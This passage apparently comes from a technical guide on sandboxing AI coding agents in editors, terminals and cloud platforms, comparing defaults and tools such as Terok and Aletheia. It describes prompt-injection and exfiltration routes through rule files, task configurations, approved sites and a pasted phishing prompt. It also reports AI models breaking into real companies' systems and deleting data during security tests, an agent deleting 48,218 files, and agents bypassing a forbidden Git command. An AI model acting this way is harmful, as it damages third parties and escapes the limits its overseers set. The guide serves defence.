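This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. As a result, code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. The fix is still a clear improvement, because the original filter let the upload through without any such takeover.

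Few teams can copy this fix for an outside service, because their proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and know how the service identifies accounts. Limiting the type of request is easier. Sandlock, for example, can allow a program to fetch certain pages from a site but not to send files there, though it also has to decrypt encrypted traffic first. Even this can fail if the approved service fetches pages for its users, because a request for a page can carry data. Ghosh gives the example of a service that downloads packages for the Go programming language. He says Tracekit Box doesn't evaluate what an agent sends to an approved site. A company can reduce the problem by keeping its own copies of the packages its agents need.

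Anthropic also noticed that it had built the failed part itself. Up to May 2026, gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products had proved dependable. Widely used tools of this kind have withstood many more attacks than a new proxy, so a team's own filter probably deserves more testing than the virtual machine behind it.

### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install software on employees' computers that monitors for suspicious programs and file changes. When some of them evaluated Cowork, their security teams found that this software could detect a running virtual machine but couldn't monitor activity inside it, including which programs the agent had started. The isolation that protected the host from the agent also blocked this monitoring.

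Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but acknowledges that reading logs afterwards is no substitute for live monitoring. Moving the work to the cloud doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent then runs on a machine where the customer has no security software.

A sandbox can also record some of what an agent does. Of the five sandboxes that Prasakis tested, only Docker Sandboxes showed users which sites an agent had looked up. Tracekit Box keeps a signed record of outgoing connections and of the commands the host starts inside the virtual machine. It doesn't record each program that those commands start in turn, so an investigator could find out which site the agent contacted but perhaps not which program made the request.

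### Test environments with an open connection

A network filter can fail because nobody turned it on. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analyses four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. It had disclosed three of them in July and found the fourth in August. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake.

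| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a stolen credential to enter a security company's database |
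| Internal research model | It broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it realised that the target was real |

In these incidents the way out of the sandbox was already open, though models do sometimes find their own way out of a weak one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the first three cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Neither company noticed the break-ins until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by then hadn't noticed them either. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as these four.

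The test machines' open internet connection extended their blast radius to any poorly protected system online. A list of their files and keys would have suggested a small one, because the machines had no access to customer data or Anthropic's sensitive systems. The statement in the prompt did not close the connection, and it may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

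In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and dismissed evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The models were also running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, so once the connection was open, only better behavior by the models could have prevented harm.

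Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules block internet access during tests by default. The only outside connection is to the model's own service, and the key for that service stays outside the sandbox. Testers must check this configuration before every evaluation. Prompts must tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. A live monitor must alert a person and end the run if the model exceeds its limits. Before running a test that needs the internet, Anthropic assesses whether it can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds those limits.

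An ordinary team can check its own sandbox in much the same way. Before the agent starts, a small program inside the sandbox tries to reach an unapproved site, look up an external domain name and write to a forbidden folder. The agent should start only if all three attempts fail. This check is particularly useful for Claude Code because, by default, it shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start. A team can set it to refuse to run instead.

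## Agents inside code editors

In a code editor, a sandbox usually covers only some of the programs an agent can cause to run. The editor also runs extensions, background tools and the developer's own terminal, and takes some commands from project files. An agent that can write only to the project folder can still change those files, which may let it run commands outside the sandbox.

### What an editor agent inherits

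An editor agent starts with access to the open project and often to what the developer has on screen. According to the editor company JetBrains, its coding agent Junie can attach the name of the open file and any selected text to every request. Commands run in the editor's built-in terminal have the developer's own access unless a sandbox limits it. GitHub also lets terminal sessions of its assistant, Copilot, connect to a JetBrains editor and use environment variables from the editor's terminal, which may include passwords (GitHub, 2026).

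An agent can use the developer's signed-in accounts to act beyond the computer. Copilot has an optional sandbox for its commands, but according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, those commands can use the developer's Git and GitHub logins by default. A sandboxed agent can still push a branch or open a pull request. Editor extensions can also run code on the developer's machine.

The project itself contains files that the editor or a related tool executes:

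| Project file | What can happen after an agent changes it |
|---|---|
| Editor task or run configuration | The editor runs the new command the next time someone starts the task |
| Tool server configuration | The editor starts a server with the command in the file |
| Hook | A command runs at a set event, such as a commit or a new prompt |
| Build script | The editor runs it when it builds or re-imports the project |
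| Source code | Tests run it, and some background tools execute parts of it while checking for errors |
| Rule file | The agent reads it as instructions in later sessions |

### Why a limit on edits is not enough

Suppose the shop's developer lets the agent edit only the project folder but puts no limits on the terminal. The agent can then use a terminal command to change files in the home folder. The editor VS Code tries to detect commands that write outside the project and asks the developer to approve them. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that this detection is limited and that disguised commands can evade it.

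A terminal sandbox closes this gap but doesn't cover all of the agent's other actions. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that VS Code's built-in file tools run outside its sandbox, so only the editor's permission checks limit them.

A change can also take effect long after the sandboxed command has finished. For example, a planted instruction could lead the agent to alter the command behind the shop's "start test server" task. The sandbox may allow this because the task file is in the project folder. The next morning, the developer starts the server and the editor runs the altered command with the developer's full access. Docker's *Workspace trust* lists editor tasks, Git hooks and build files among the files an agent in its sandbox can change. Docker recommends reviewing them like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

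Some editors protect the best-known files that can cause code to run outside the sandbox. Zed's *Sandboxing* explains that sandboxed commands from the editor's built-in agent can't change Git's internal files, even if the user approves wider write access. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists Git hooks and VS Code settings among the paths its sandbox protects. But editors can't protect source code this way, because the agent has to edit it, and source code can also run outside the sandbox. Zed gives the example of a macro in the Rust programming language, which a background tool may execute while checking the code.

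Sometimes an agent's edit can cause code to run almost immediately. JetBrains' *Action Allowlist* warns that editing a build script can make the editor re-import the project and run code, so Junie asks before making potentially dangerous edits to these scripts. Cursor's *Agent Security* warns that if a program reloads automatically when its files change, the agent's edits may run before the developer can review them.

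### Workspace trust

Workspace trust determines whether the editor may execute anything from a project. In an untrusted project, VS Code disables tasks, debugging and settings that can run code. It also disables agents, so a developer can't ask one to inspect an unfamiliar project before trusting it. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises reading a project's executable configuration before trusting the project, because tool servers defined there can then start without another prompt.

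Requiring the developer to trust a project protects mainly against files that were already in it. Agents work only after the developer has granted trust, so this requirement does little to stop an agent from changing a task that the editor will later run.

Cursor supports workspace trust but leaves it off by default. Its restricted mode breaks the AI features, and Cursor recommends opening untrusted projects in a basic text editor instead.

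### Default settings compared

The table compares the documented defaults of four editor agents. The VS Code column covers Copilot sessions with manual permissions, and the Cursor column covers Auto-review, the mode Cursor has recommended as the default since May 2026.

| | VS Code with Copilot | Cursor | JetBrains with Junie | Zed Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace trust | Required before agents can run | Off | Not covered in the Junie guide | Zed's project trust also governs the agent's tools |
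| Edits inside the project | Saved directly, with approval for some sensitive files | Saved directly, except for configuration files | Junie asks first | Depends on tool permissions |
| Changes outside the project | VS Code asks about those it detects | Cursor asks first | Junie asks first | The sandbox blocks commands from making them without approval |
| Terminal commands | Common read-only commands run, and risky ones need approval | Approved commands run, others use the sandbox if they can, and a classifier judges the rest | Junie asks first | Tool permissions apply, then the sandbox |
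| Sandbox | Optional preview feature | Yes, for terminal commands | None described | Yes, for terminal commands and web requests |
| Network access inside the sandbox | Open | Common development sites | Not applicable | Blocked until the user approves |

Zed advises users to keep its sandbox enabled but doesn't explicitly say that it is on by default. If the sandbox can't start on Linux, Zed may run a command without it and show a warning.

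Cursor and Zed limit terminal commands mainly with sandboxes, while VS Code and JetBrains rely more on the developer's approval. Cursor and Zed therefore have safer defaults for terminal commands, but their sandboxes, like Claude Code's, let commands read most files on the computer. Since October, Cursor has offered a stricter mode that asks before reading files outside the project.

Cursor's list of approved sites is also broad. It includes GitHub and several file-storage services, where an attacker may have an account, as in the Claude Cowork attack. A team can replace the list with a shorter one.

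In VS Code, turning on the sandbox can unexpectedly reduce approval prompts, because Copilot may approve a sandboxed command before it checks the developer's rules. A rule that normally requires a prompt then has no effect. VS Code can also give an agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the project's files. Sessions in a worktree always run without approval prompts, even though a worktree doesn't limit access to the rest of the computer or the network.

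Junie's defaults differ even among JetBrains products. In ReSharper, an extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio, Junie edits project files and runs simple commands such as `dotnet build` without asking, according to JetBrains' *AI Assistant. Junie options*. A build can execute commands from files that the agent has just edited, so even a simple command may be harmful.

### The same assistant in different editors

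Copilot is available in JetBrains editors through GitHub's plugin and through JetBrains' AI chat. GitHub added sandbox settings to its plugin as a preview in July 2026. By September, these settings appeared only if the user's organisation had enabled preview features or set a sandbox policy. JetBrains' documentation for the AI chat, *GitHub Copilot*, describes approval prompts and a switch to turn them off, but no sandbox. In VS Code, a developer can turn on the sandbox from the chat's permissions menu.

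The differences for Claude Code were larger. When GitHub added it to the JetBrains plugin in June, the plugin approved every file edit and tool call automatically. Two weeks later, GitHub added permission modes, including one that asks before edits. JetBrains says that in its AI chat, Claude asks by default before running commands or changing files. Zed's sandbox doesn't cover external agents, so they have only the limits that their own harnesses provide.

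A company's restrictions may not apply to every agent in an editor. When a company sets central restrictions for Copilot, Microsoft disables Claude and Codex in VS Code because those two agents can't enforce them. An administrator can allow the two agents anyway, but they still won't follow the restrictions. A team therefore has to check each combination of agent, plugin and editor that its developers use.

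### Sandboxing the whole editor

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts. The advice comes from the company's AI red team, which tests AI systems by attacking them. Many products sandbox only the agent's shell commands, while hooks, tool servers and scripts often run outside the sandbox. If the whole editor is sandboxed, an altered task or build script runs under the same limits as the agent.

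NVIDIA recommends this measure but considers three others mandatory: limiting network access, blocking writes outside the project, and preventing agents from changing any configuration file, even with the user's approval. Only the developer should edit those files, by hand.

Sandboxing the whole editor also restricts the developer. Debuggers and extensions may need access that the sandbox blocks, and the developer has to set up tools and logins again inside it. Prasakis's respondents had similar complaints about sandboxes for agents, and a sandbox around the editor extends these problems to work that involves no agent. If the team responds by giving the sandbox access to the home folder and all the usual logins, much of the benefit disappears.

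NVIDIA also wants every exception to be approved each time, because an attacker could reuse a saved approval. This could add to approval fatigue, so the red team relies on narrow lists of permitted actions to keep approval prompts rare. That seems workable for a project with stable tools, but less so for one whose agent often needs new packages and sites.

For a developer's own projects, a terminal sandbox with protected configuration files is probably a reasonable compromise. The developer still has to review source code and build files, which remain a risk. An unfamiliar project justifies a sandbox around the whole editor, because its files may be malicious from the start and the developer has less reason to give the project access to personal accounts. Microsoft suggests running VS Code in a container when prompt injection is a concern. The protection ends if the developer copies the project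 out of the container and runs it elsewhere.

### Rule files

A rule file gives agents standing instructions for a project, such as how to name functions or run tests. AGENTS.md is a common format that several agents can read, while formats such as CLAUDE.md and Cursor rules are product-specific. Junie adds the contents of AGENTS.md to every task. An attacker who can change the file can therefore influence many sessions, and the agent may treat the planted text as the project's own policy.

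Developers often copy agent configuration files between projects. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 of these files from 10,008 public repositories. About 10% were exact duplicates of files in independent repositories, and in three quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations. A harmful rule could spread the same way. Fewer than 1% of the files declared any limits on the agent's permissions, though Madatha calls that figure fragile because the search program was unreliable.

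### How Aletheia tests rule files

A harmful rule in a project's rule file can be hard to recognise because legitimate rules also tell agents to run programs and contact websites. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs the access that a rule requests. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first.

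1. A language model translates the rule into separate permissions. The upload needs three: to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server.
2. The agent performs the task in a sandbox that allows all three.
3. It repeats the task from the original files with one permission removed. The rule stays unchanged, so the agent still reads the instruction to upload the archive.
4. The system restores that permission, removes the next one and repeats the task until it has tested all three.
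5. The same functional tests check the code after each run.

Aletheia flags a permission *p* under this condition:

*p* is unnecessary = the task succeeds with *p*, and succeeds without *p*, and removing *p* reduces the agent's access

Permissions can overlap. If the agent may read the whole folder, it can still read the archive after losing its separate permission to do so, and the team can't learn anything about that permission from a successful run. The team also has to define the tests and the agent's basic access independently of the rule. Otherwise, an attacker could make the upload count as part of the task.

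A rule with *n* permissions needs *n* + 1 runs, or four in this example. Aletheia does not find the smallest set of permissions for a task. An agent with two editing tools may need one of them, but not both. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have failed for another reason.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 attack rules and 85 benign ones. It flagged every attack rule and three benign rules, a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. Testing a benign rule took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. They don't report the time or cost for the attack rules.

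The perfect detection rate comes from a narrow test. The researchers tested every rule on the same renaming task, which needs little more than permission to edit code and run tests, so an upload or a search for passwords was clearly unnecessary. They used only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and limited each run to eight turns. They don't report how many of the 82 unflagged benign rules requested extra access, or how many runs failed. A failed run cannot produce an alarm, so failures may partly explain the low false-alarm rate.

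Because the sample has only 85 benign rules, the true false-alarm rate for similar files could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%. Even at 3.5%, a team can expect about 35 false alarms for each real attack if one in 1,000 rule files is malicious. A flagged rule may support a different task. For example, a rule about publishing software is useless for renaming a function but necessary for a release.

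Aletheia also can't detect a harmful rule that needs no extra access, such as one instructing the agent to weaken a password check in a file it already has permission to edit. Shi and colleagues' method is therefore best suited to checking new rule files before a team adopts them, using tasks that resemble the team's real work.

### What a watching developer adds

A developer at the editor can notice when the agent has misunderstood the request and stop it. The developer may also know things the agent doesn't, such as who owns a branch or which server customers are using. Reading the changes before committing them can catch an altered task or build script, as long as the developer checks more than the main source files.

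The agent usually saves its edits before the developer reviews them, and VS Code's list of changed files can miss changes made by commands and external tools. Microsoft recommends checking untracked files, actual test results and any changes to outside services, rather than relying on the agent's summary. Stopping the agent doesn't undo a command or network request that has already finished. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took a single request, so noticing it afterwards would have been too late. Restoring a checkpoint recovers supported files in the project, but not a deleted database.

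Developers also don't always watch editor agents as they work. In June, Microsoft (2026) began making background sessions the default for Copilot in JetBrains editors, which makes it easier to run several tasks at once. A session still notifies the developer when it needs input or permission, but the developer may be busy with other work and may not have seen any of the steps that led to the request.

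## Agents in the terminal

Unlike a code editor, which opens one project, a terminal gives access to the developer's whole account. An agent started there runs commands with the developer's own permissions, so they start in the project folder but aren't confined to it.

### What a shell exposes

The shell is the program that reads typed commands and runs them. The table lists what an agent without a sandbox inherits from it.

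| What the agent inherits | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Home folder | Other projects, saved passwords, and startup files that run whenever the developer opens a terminal |
| SSH keys | Every server that accepts them, and often the shared code repositories |
| Cloud logins | Anything the developer's role permits at the provider, such as deleting storage |
| Environment variables | Services whose keys or passwords the developer has loaded into the session |
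| Place on the network | Internal databases and websites that accept any machine inside the company |

SSH is the usual way to log in to another machine. Developers often protect an SSH key with a passphrase, but a background helper can hold the unlocked key for later use. A command can then log in to a server through the helper without opening the key file, so hiding the file doesn't prevent the login. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the local channels that such helpers use unless the developer opens them.

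In the shop example, if the developer's SSH key also opens the live server, the team has to extend the trace to every file and password the developer's account can read there.

Commands that seem only to read can also run code or expose private data. Claude Code normally runs simple ones such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep` without a prompt, but Anthropic lists several exceptions for Manual mode. Listing the running programs needs approval if the list could include their environment variables. Moving to another folder and running Git there also needs approval, because Git can run that folder's hooks. On Windows, any command that names a network path needs approval, because opening the path can send the user's Windows credentials to the machine it names.

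### Interactive, unattended and remote sessions

In an interactive session, the developer can answer prompts and stop the agent. According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise the direction of the work instead of each step. This works only if they notice a problem in time, which is harder when commands are long or several agents run at once.

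A script can also start an agent with nobody at the keyboard, for example every night. Current versions of Claude Code start such runs in Manual mode and block any action that would need approval, so the developer has to allow the necessary actions beforehand or choose auto mode. For automated jobs, Anthropic offers a stricter mode, `dontAsk`, which blocks everything that would otherwise produce a prompt.

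Claude Code normally asks before its first read outside the project. In an unattended auto mode session, it reads the file without asking, unless someone has turned on a setting that blocks such reads. Saved approvals also apply to later sessions in the same repository, so a command that a developer approved while watching may run months later in an unattended session.

When an agent works on a remote server, the limits on it depend on where it runs. If it runs on the developer's laptop and logs in to the server for each command, a laptop sandbox can block the connection but can't control what a command does on the server. If the agent runs on the server itself, it has the rights of the developer's account there. It sometimes has the machine's rights too, because a cloud machine can often get credentials from an internal address that any program on it can contact.

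Newer versions of Claude Code's auto mode block requests to that address by default. They also block reading the host's own certificates and connecting to neighbouring containers that the agent didn't start. The classifier that enforces these rules can make mistakes, so the team should still give the machine a role with few rights. If the agent works inside a container on the server, Claude Code's sandbox may need a weaker mode to start. Anthropic recommends that mode only when something else already isolates the agent.

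### Settings that ran before the trust prompt

Just starting an agent in an unfamiliar folder used to be risky. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a pull request, and the repository contains a settings file with a hook that holds an attacker's command. Claude Code read that file during startup, before asking "Do you trust this folder?", so the command ran before the developer could answer.

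The model played no part in this, so a more careful model wouldn't have helped. Anthropic fixed all three cases by having the tool read and run project configuration only after the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though both happen on the user's own machine.

After the fix, more depends on the user's answer. Someone who has just downloaded a repository to review it has an obvious reason to accept, and the hook can then run. A trusted project's settings can also add writable folders to the sandbox, because Claude Code combines the lists set by the project, the user and the company. As of May 2026, permission to read a folder also overrode a rule that blocked reading it, so a project could apparently restore access to a folder that the user had blocked. Administrators can prevent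 this by having Claude Code apply only the read permissions they set.

A project can't loosen everything, though. Claude Code ignores project settings that would start a session in auto mode or turn off permission prompts.

### A harmful prompt pasted by the user

The trust prompt helps when the danger is in the project's files, but in Anthropic's phishing exercise it was in the user's own message. An employee received an email asking for help with a task, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. One step in the prompt told Claude to encode the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address.

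Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that prompt could be from about 80% to nearly 100%. The exercise involved one employee, so it can't show how many others would have pasted the prompt.

Checks based on the user's intent fail here because the instruction does come from the user, whom the attacker has deceived. A filter that scans web pages and tool results for planted text doesn't scan the user's message, and an approval prompt goes to the same deceived user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

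File and network limits apply regardless of who gave the instruction, but Claude Code's standard sandbox settings, as of May 2026, would not have been strict enough. Commands could still read the credentials, and a deceived user might approve the outside address. To stop this attack reliably, a team has to block both commands and the built-in file tools from reading the credentials folder. It should also use an administrator-controlled list of allowed addresses, so that unknown ones are refused without asking the user.

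Staff also shared the prompt in the company's Slack chat, where someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might follow it. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### The deletion of 48,000 files

An agent with a shell can cause serious damage by mistake. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds (TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* was among the first reports). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the project as software for analysing historical stock-options data.

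The agent finished 10 of its 11 repair tasks without trouble, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the files for testing repairs without touching the originals. According to Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

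The script logged 55,550 deletions, including 7,332 from the old mirror. It also damaged the project's local Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their stored contents were gone. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. The agent reported its mistake and told the developer to stop and read, but the script had already finished.

The story depends on the developer's own account, and the Reddit post has since disappeared. The post's figures are consistent with each other, but Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The described mistake is plausible because a deletion script that treats links as ordinary folders would behave this way.

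Asking the developer to approve the script might not have helped, because deleting the old mirror was part of the task and the danger depended on 614 folders being links. An automatic reviewer could also miss the links if it doesn't receive the results of earlier commands. Claude Code checks where links lead before it automatically approves a simple deletion in the project, but it doesn't do this for every deletion inside a script the agent has written.

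A sandbox would have helped only if the live files had been outside the folder the agent could write to. On Windows, Claude Code's built-in sandbox also works only through WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. A recent copy in a remote repository would have made most of the loss repairable if the agent couldn't delete that copy too.

Users have reported similar losses with OpenAI's Codex. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on the company's forum, one user writes that they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project and it began deleting files across the whole drive. The user estimated the loss at 700 gigabytes. This report is also unverified, and it concerns the desktop app, not the terminal version.

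### Default limits compared

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI all run in a terminal, but their default settings give developers different protection.

Claude Code relies mainly on its classifier. Interactive sessions normally start in auto mode, and as of May 2026 the developer had to turn on the sandbox separately. Anthropic publishes a long list of actions that the classifier blocks by default. Several matter particularly in a terminal, including opening a remote shell on a sensitive machine and starting another agent without approval or isolation. The classifier also blocks the agent from typing into its own Claude Code window, because doing so could let it change its permissions.

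Other actions that the classifier normally allows may surprise a team. The agent can read the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, and send each credential to the service it belongs to. It can also push code to the repository's main branch. In the shop example, the push could reach production if the branch deploys automatically. A deny rule can block ordinary push commands, but the repository's branch protection is a firmer limit.

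When the developer turns on the sandbox, commands in auto mode have no network access by default. The agent has to list the sites a command needs, and approving the list gives access to that command only, rather than opening the sites permanently. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside. A developer can disable this exception, so that the command stays in the sandbox unless the settings specifically exempt it.

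Codex relies more on its sandbox, which keeps the network off by default. This helps with the pasted prompt because the sandbox blocks the outgoing connection first, although a deceived user could still approve it. Claude Code's default interrupts the user less often but depends more on a model to detect the danger.

In Gemini CLI, the limits on the agent depend heavily on the mode. Chen and colleagues' tests showed that Plan mode strongly limits the agent by removing its command tool. That suits a developer who only wants the agent to inspect a project, but the agent can't run the project's tests in this mode.

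### Terok's scopes and safeguards

A developer can also run the agent in a separate environment that lacks the shell's usual access. Terok, an open-source tool from researchers at the German centre HZDR, does this for several terminal agents, including Claude Code and Codex. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* treats the agent, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted, and the host computer and isolation software as trusted.

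Terok's developers first assumed a container would be enough, but soon found that it left other things exposed. They now distinguish five areas, or scopes, and use four safeguards: a container, a firewall for outgoing traffic, a Git gateway and a credential vault.

| Scope | What it includes | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Local environment | The developer's computer, with personal files and other projects | Container and firewall |
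| Container | The agent, its tools and its working copy | The agent may change anything here |
| Git forge | The real repository on a service such as GitHub, its team roles, pipeline and releases | Git gateway and firewall |
| Model provider | The service that runs the model, and the key to it | Credential vault, with the firewall as a second barrier |
| Rest of the world | Package sites, other services and the people who use the software | Firewall, and the developer's review of the code |

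Each task runs in its own container, without administrator rights on the host. A micro-VM is an experimental alternative. The firewall has a separate list of approved addresses for each task and prompts the user about new ones through desktop notifications. It also keeps a log. The vault uses secret injection to keep keys outside the container.

In the phishing exercise, this arrangement would have kept the employee's cloud credentials out of the agent's reach, as long as nobody had copied them into the container. The firewall would also have required approval before the agent could connect to the outside address. A deceived employee might have given that approval, and the agent could then have sent out the project's source code.

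The deletion would probably have destroyed only the container's copy of the files. But the developer would have needed a different setup, because Terok depends on Linux components and can't run directly on Windows.

### A commit's path to the real repository

The Git gateway is a local repository between the agent and the real one. Suppose the shop's agent repairs the date test and saves the repair as a commit:

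1. Before the container starts, Terok copies the real repository into a new gateway repository for this task. The login for the real repository stays in the vault.
2. The agent takes its working copy from the gateway, repairs the test and commits the change. Git works normally, but the agent has access only to the gateway.
3. The agent pushes the commit to the gateway, where it stays in quarantine.
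4. The developer examines the result and chooses which commits or files to accept.
5. The developer sends the accepted changes to the real repository.

A pipeline triggered by the real repository can't run on the agent's commit until the fifth step. In the gateway, the agent can make dozens of small commits, merge branches or even ruin the history without affecting the team. It can't read a confidential branch that the gateway doesn't contain.

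In the fourth step, the developer can safely read a change, but running its tests in an ordinary terminal gives the agent's code the developer's full access. The tests should run in the container or another sandbox instead.

The gateway doesn't yet handle pull requests or issues, so the developer has to create them separately. The Terok team hopes to pass them safely in both directions later.

### Why Terok leaves the agent unrestricted

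Terok lets the agent run any command inside the container without asking. Its developers argue that most of an agent's value comes from working without interruption, because it can then correct its own errors, look up missing information and install the packages it needs. The same model can therefore produce better results, and one developer can run several agents at once.

They also consider approval prompts, command rules, instructions in the prompt and supervising models unreliable. They expect most developers to eventually choose "allow all", and they cite reports of agents running Git through a Python script when the Git command was forbidden.

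This is a good argument for putting the firmest limits outside the agent, but a weaker one for dropping all checks inside the container. An automatic reviewer can still prevent some mistakes that would waste hours of work. An "unrestricted" agent also still has limited network access. It needs outside connections to look things up and install packages, so an agent that needs many new sites will bring back the interruptions that Terok is meant to avoid. The list of sites approved in advance reduces these interruptions, but source code could leak through any site on it.

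### The review that remains

The gateway protects the real repository only if the developer notices harmful changes before forwarding them. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* admits that this review puts some of the burden back on the developer and is difficult, especially if the agent hides malicious code. But the developer can review a larger finished piece of work instead of every command.

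A developer may read one change of 2,000 lines less carefully than ten changes of 200. The paper cites a study by Siddiq and colleagues of more than 33,000 agent-written pull requests, which found that proper reviews, especially security checks, required more human effort. Terok's developers accept that total human effort may therefore not fall when agents write the code.

The Terok paper doesn't measure how long reviews take or test how many harmful changes reviewers catch. For a small repair, checking the result once is probably less work than approving each command. When several agents work in parallel, the developer's review time may limit how much code can safely leave the gateway.

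## Agents on cloud platforms

Some cloud agents are coding agents that work on a temporary machine run by a provider, where they edit a copy of a repository and propose a change. Their limits come mainly from the machine and from what the provider lets them send back to the repository. Other agents operate a company's cloud infrastructure, for example by creating databases or stopping servers. These are limited mainly by their role, which is the set of rights they have with the cloud provider.

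### From task to pull request

Suppose the shop's developer hands the failing date test to Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted version of Codex. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how such a task runs:

1. OpenAI prepares a container with the shop's code and runs the team's setup script, which installs the packages the project needs. The script can use the internet and any secrets the team has stored, such as a password for a private package site.
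2. OpenAI removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access.
3. The agent edits the code and runs the tests until it has a repair.
4. It presents its answer with a diff, which lists the changed lines.
5. The developer reads the diff and decides whether to open a pull request.

If someone has planted an instruction in the date file, the agent reads it only in the third step, when it has no stored secret to steal and no open connection. But a setup script may write a password to a file, such as a package manager's settings file, which stays in the container after OpenAI removes the secret. OpenAI caches the container for up to 12 hours after setup. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone who uses the environment shares that cache, so the password could end up in colleagues' sessions.

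Claude Code on the web follows similar steps on a virtual machine, but Anthropic says the agent pushes its branch to GitHub before the developer reviews the diff. The limits on that push therefore matter more.

### Four hosted agents compared

The table compares the defaults of these two products with those of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent) and Google's Jules. Some of Google's notes on Jules date from 2025, so the details for Jules may have changed.

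| | Claude Code on the web | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent | Jules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets the agent can read | Environment variables, but not "network secrets" | Environment variables, but not stored secrets | "Agents" secrets, during setup and the task | Environment variables that the user enables for the task |
| Internet access | Package sites and many other listed addresses | Open during setup, then off | Package sites and GitHub's own services, but open during setup | On |
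| Branches the agent can write to | Any that GitHub's rules allow | The user opens the pull request | One branch per task | It publishes a new branch |
| What survives the session | Pushed work, the conversation, and a setup snapshot for about seven days | The setup cache, for up to 12 hours | Pushed work and session logs | Published branches and a setup snapshot |

Codex has the strictest defaults against theft, but they also block some ordinary work. For example, the agent can't download a package that the setup script didn't install. OpenAI lets teams allow internet access to listed sites only, and also block all requests except those that normally just fetch data.

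Anthropic's network secrets use secret injection, which lets the agent use a key while it works but not read it. According to Anthropic, the setup script can't use the key, because injection depends on a proxy that Claude Code connects to only after the script has finished. A team that needs a private package can have the agent install it later in the session.

Network secrets are fairly new. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still warned that there was no dedicated store for secrets and that anyone using an environment could read its variables. Teams that stored a key as a variable should replace it and store the new key as a network secret.

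GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* explains that Copilot has its own category of secrets and can't read the secrets a team has stored for its build pipeline. The agent's commands can read everything in Copilot's category except keys reserved for tool servers. GitHub masks the values in the session logs, but masking doesn't stop a command from sending them elsewhere.

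Google's *FAQ* describes a fresh virtual machine with internet access for each task and warns users not to commit secrets to their repositories. It mentions no list of approved sites. Google's *Use Environment Variables In Jules* (2025) says that once a user enables environment variables for a task, they stay available until the task ends. An agent following a planted instruction could therefore have both a key and an open internet connection in the same session.

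The default lists of approved sites are also broad. Claude Code's list covers every address under `amazonaws.com`, Google's cloud storage, and GitHub's site for sharing text snippets. An attacker with an account on one of these services could receive stolen code through it, as in the Claude Cowork attack. A team can switch off the default list and approve only the sites its project needs.

Copilot's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts with its command tool. GitHub says the firewall doesn't apply to tool servers or setup steps, and that a sophisticated attack may get around it. By default, anyone who can write to the repository can edit the file that defines the setup steps, so GitHub recommends requiring a designated reviewer for changes to that file.

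### How a Git proxy limits pushes

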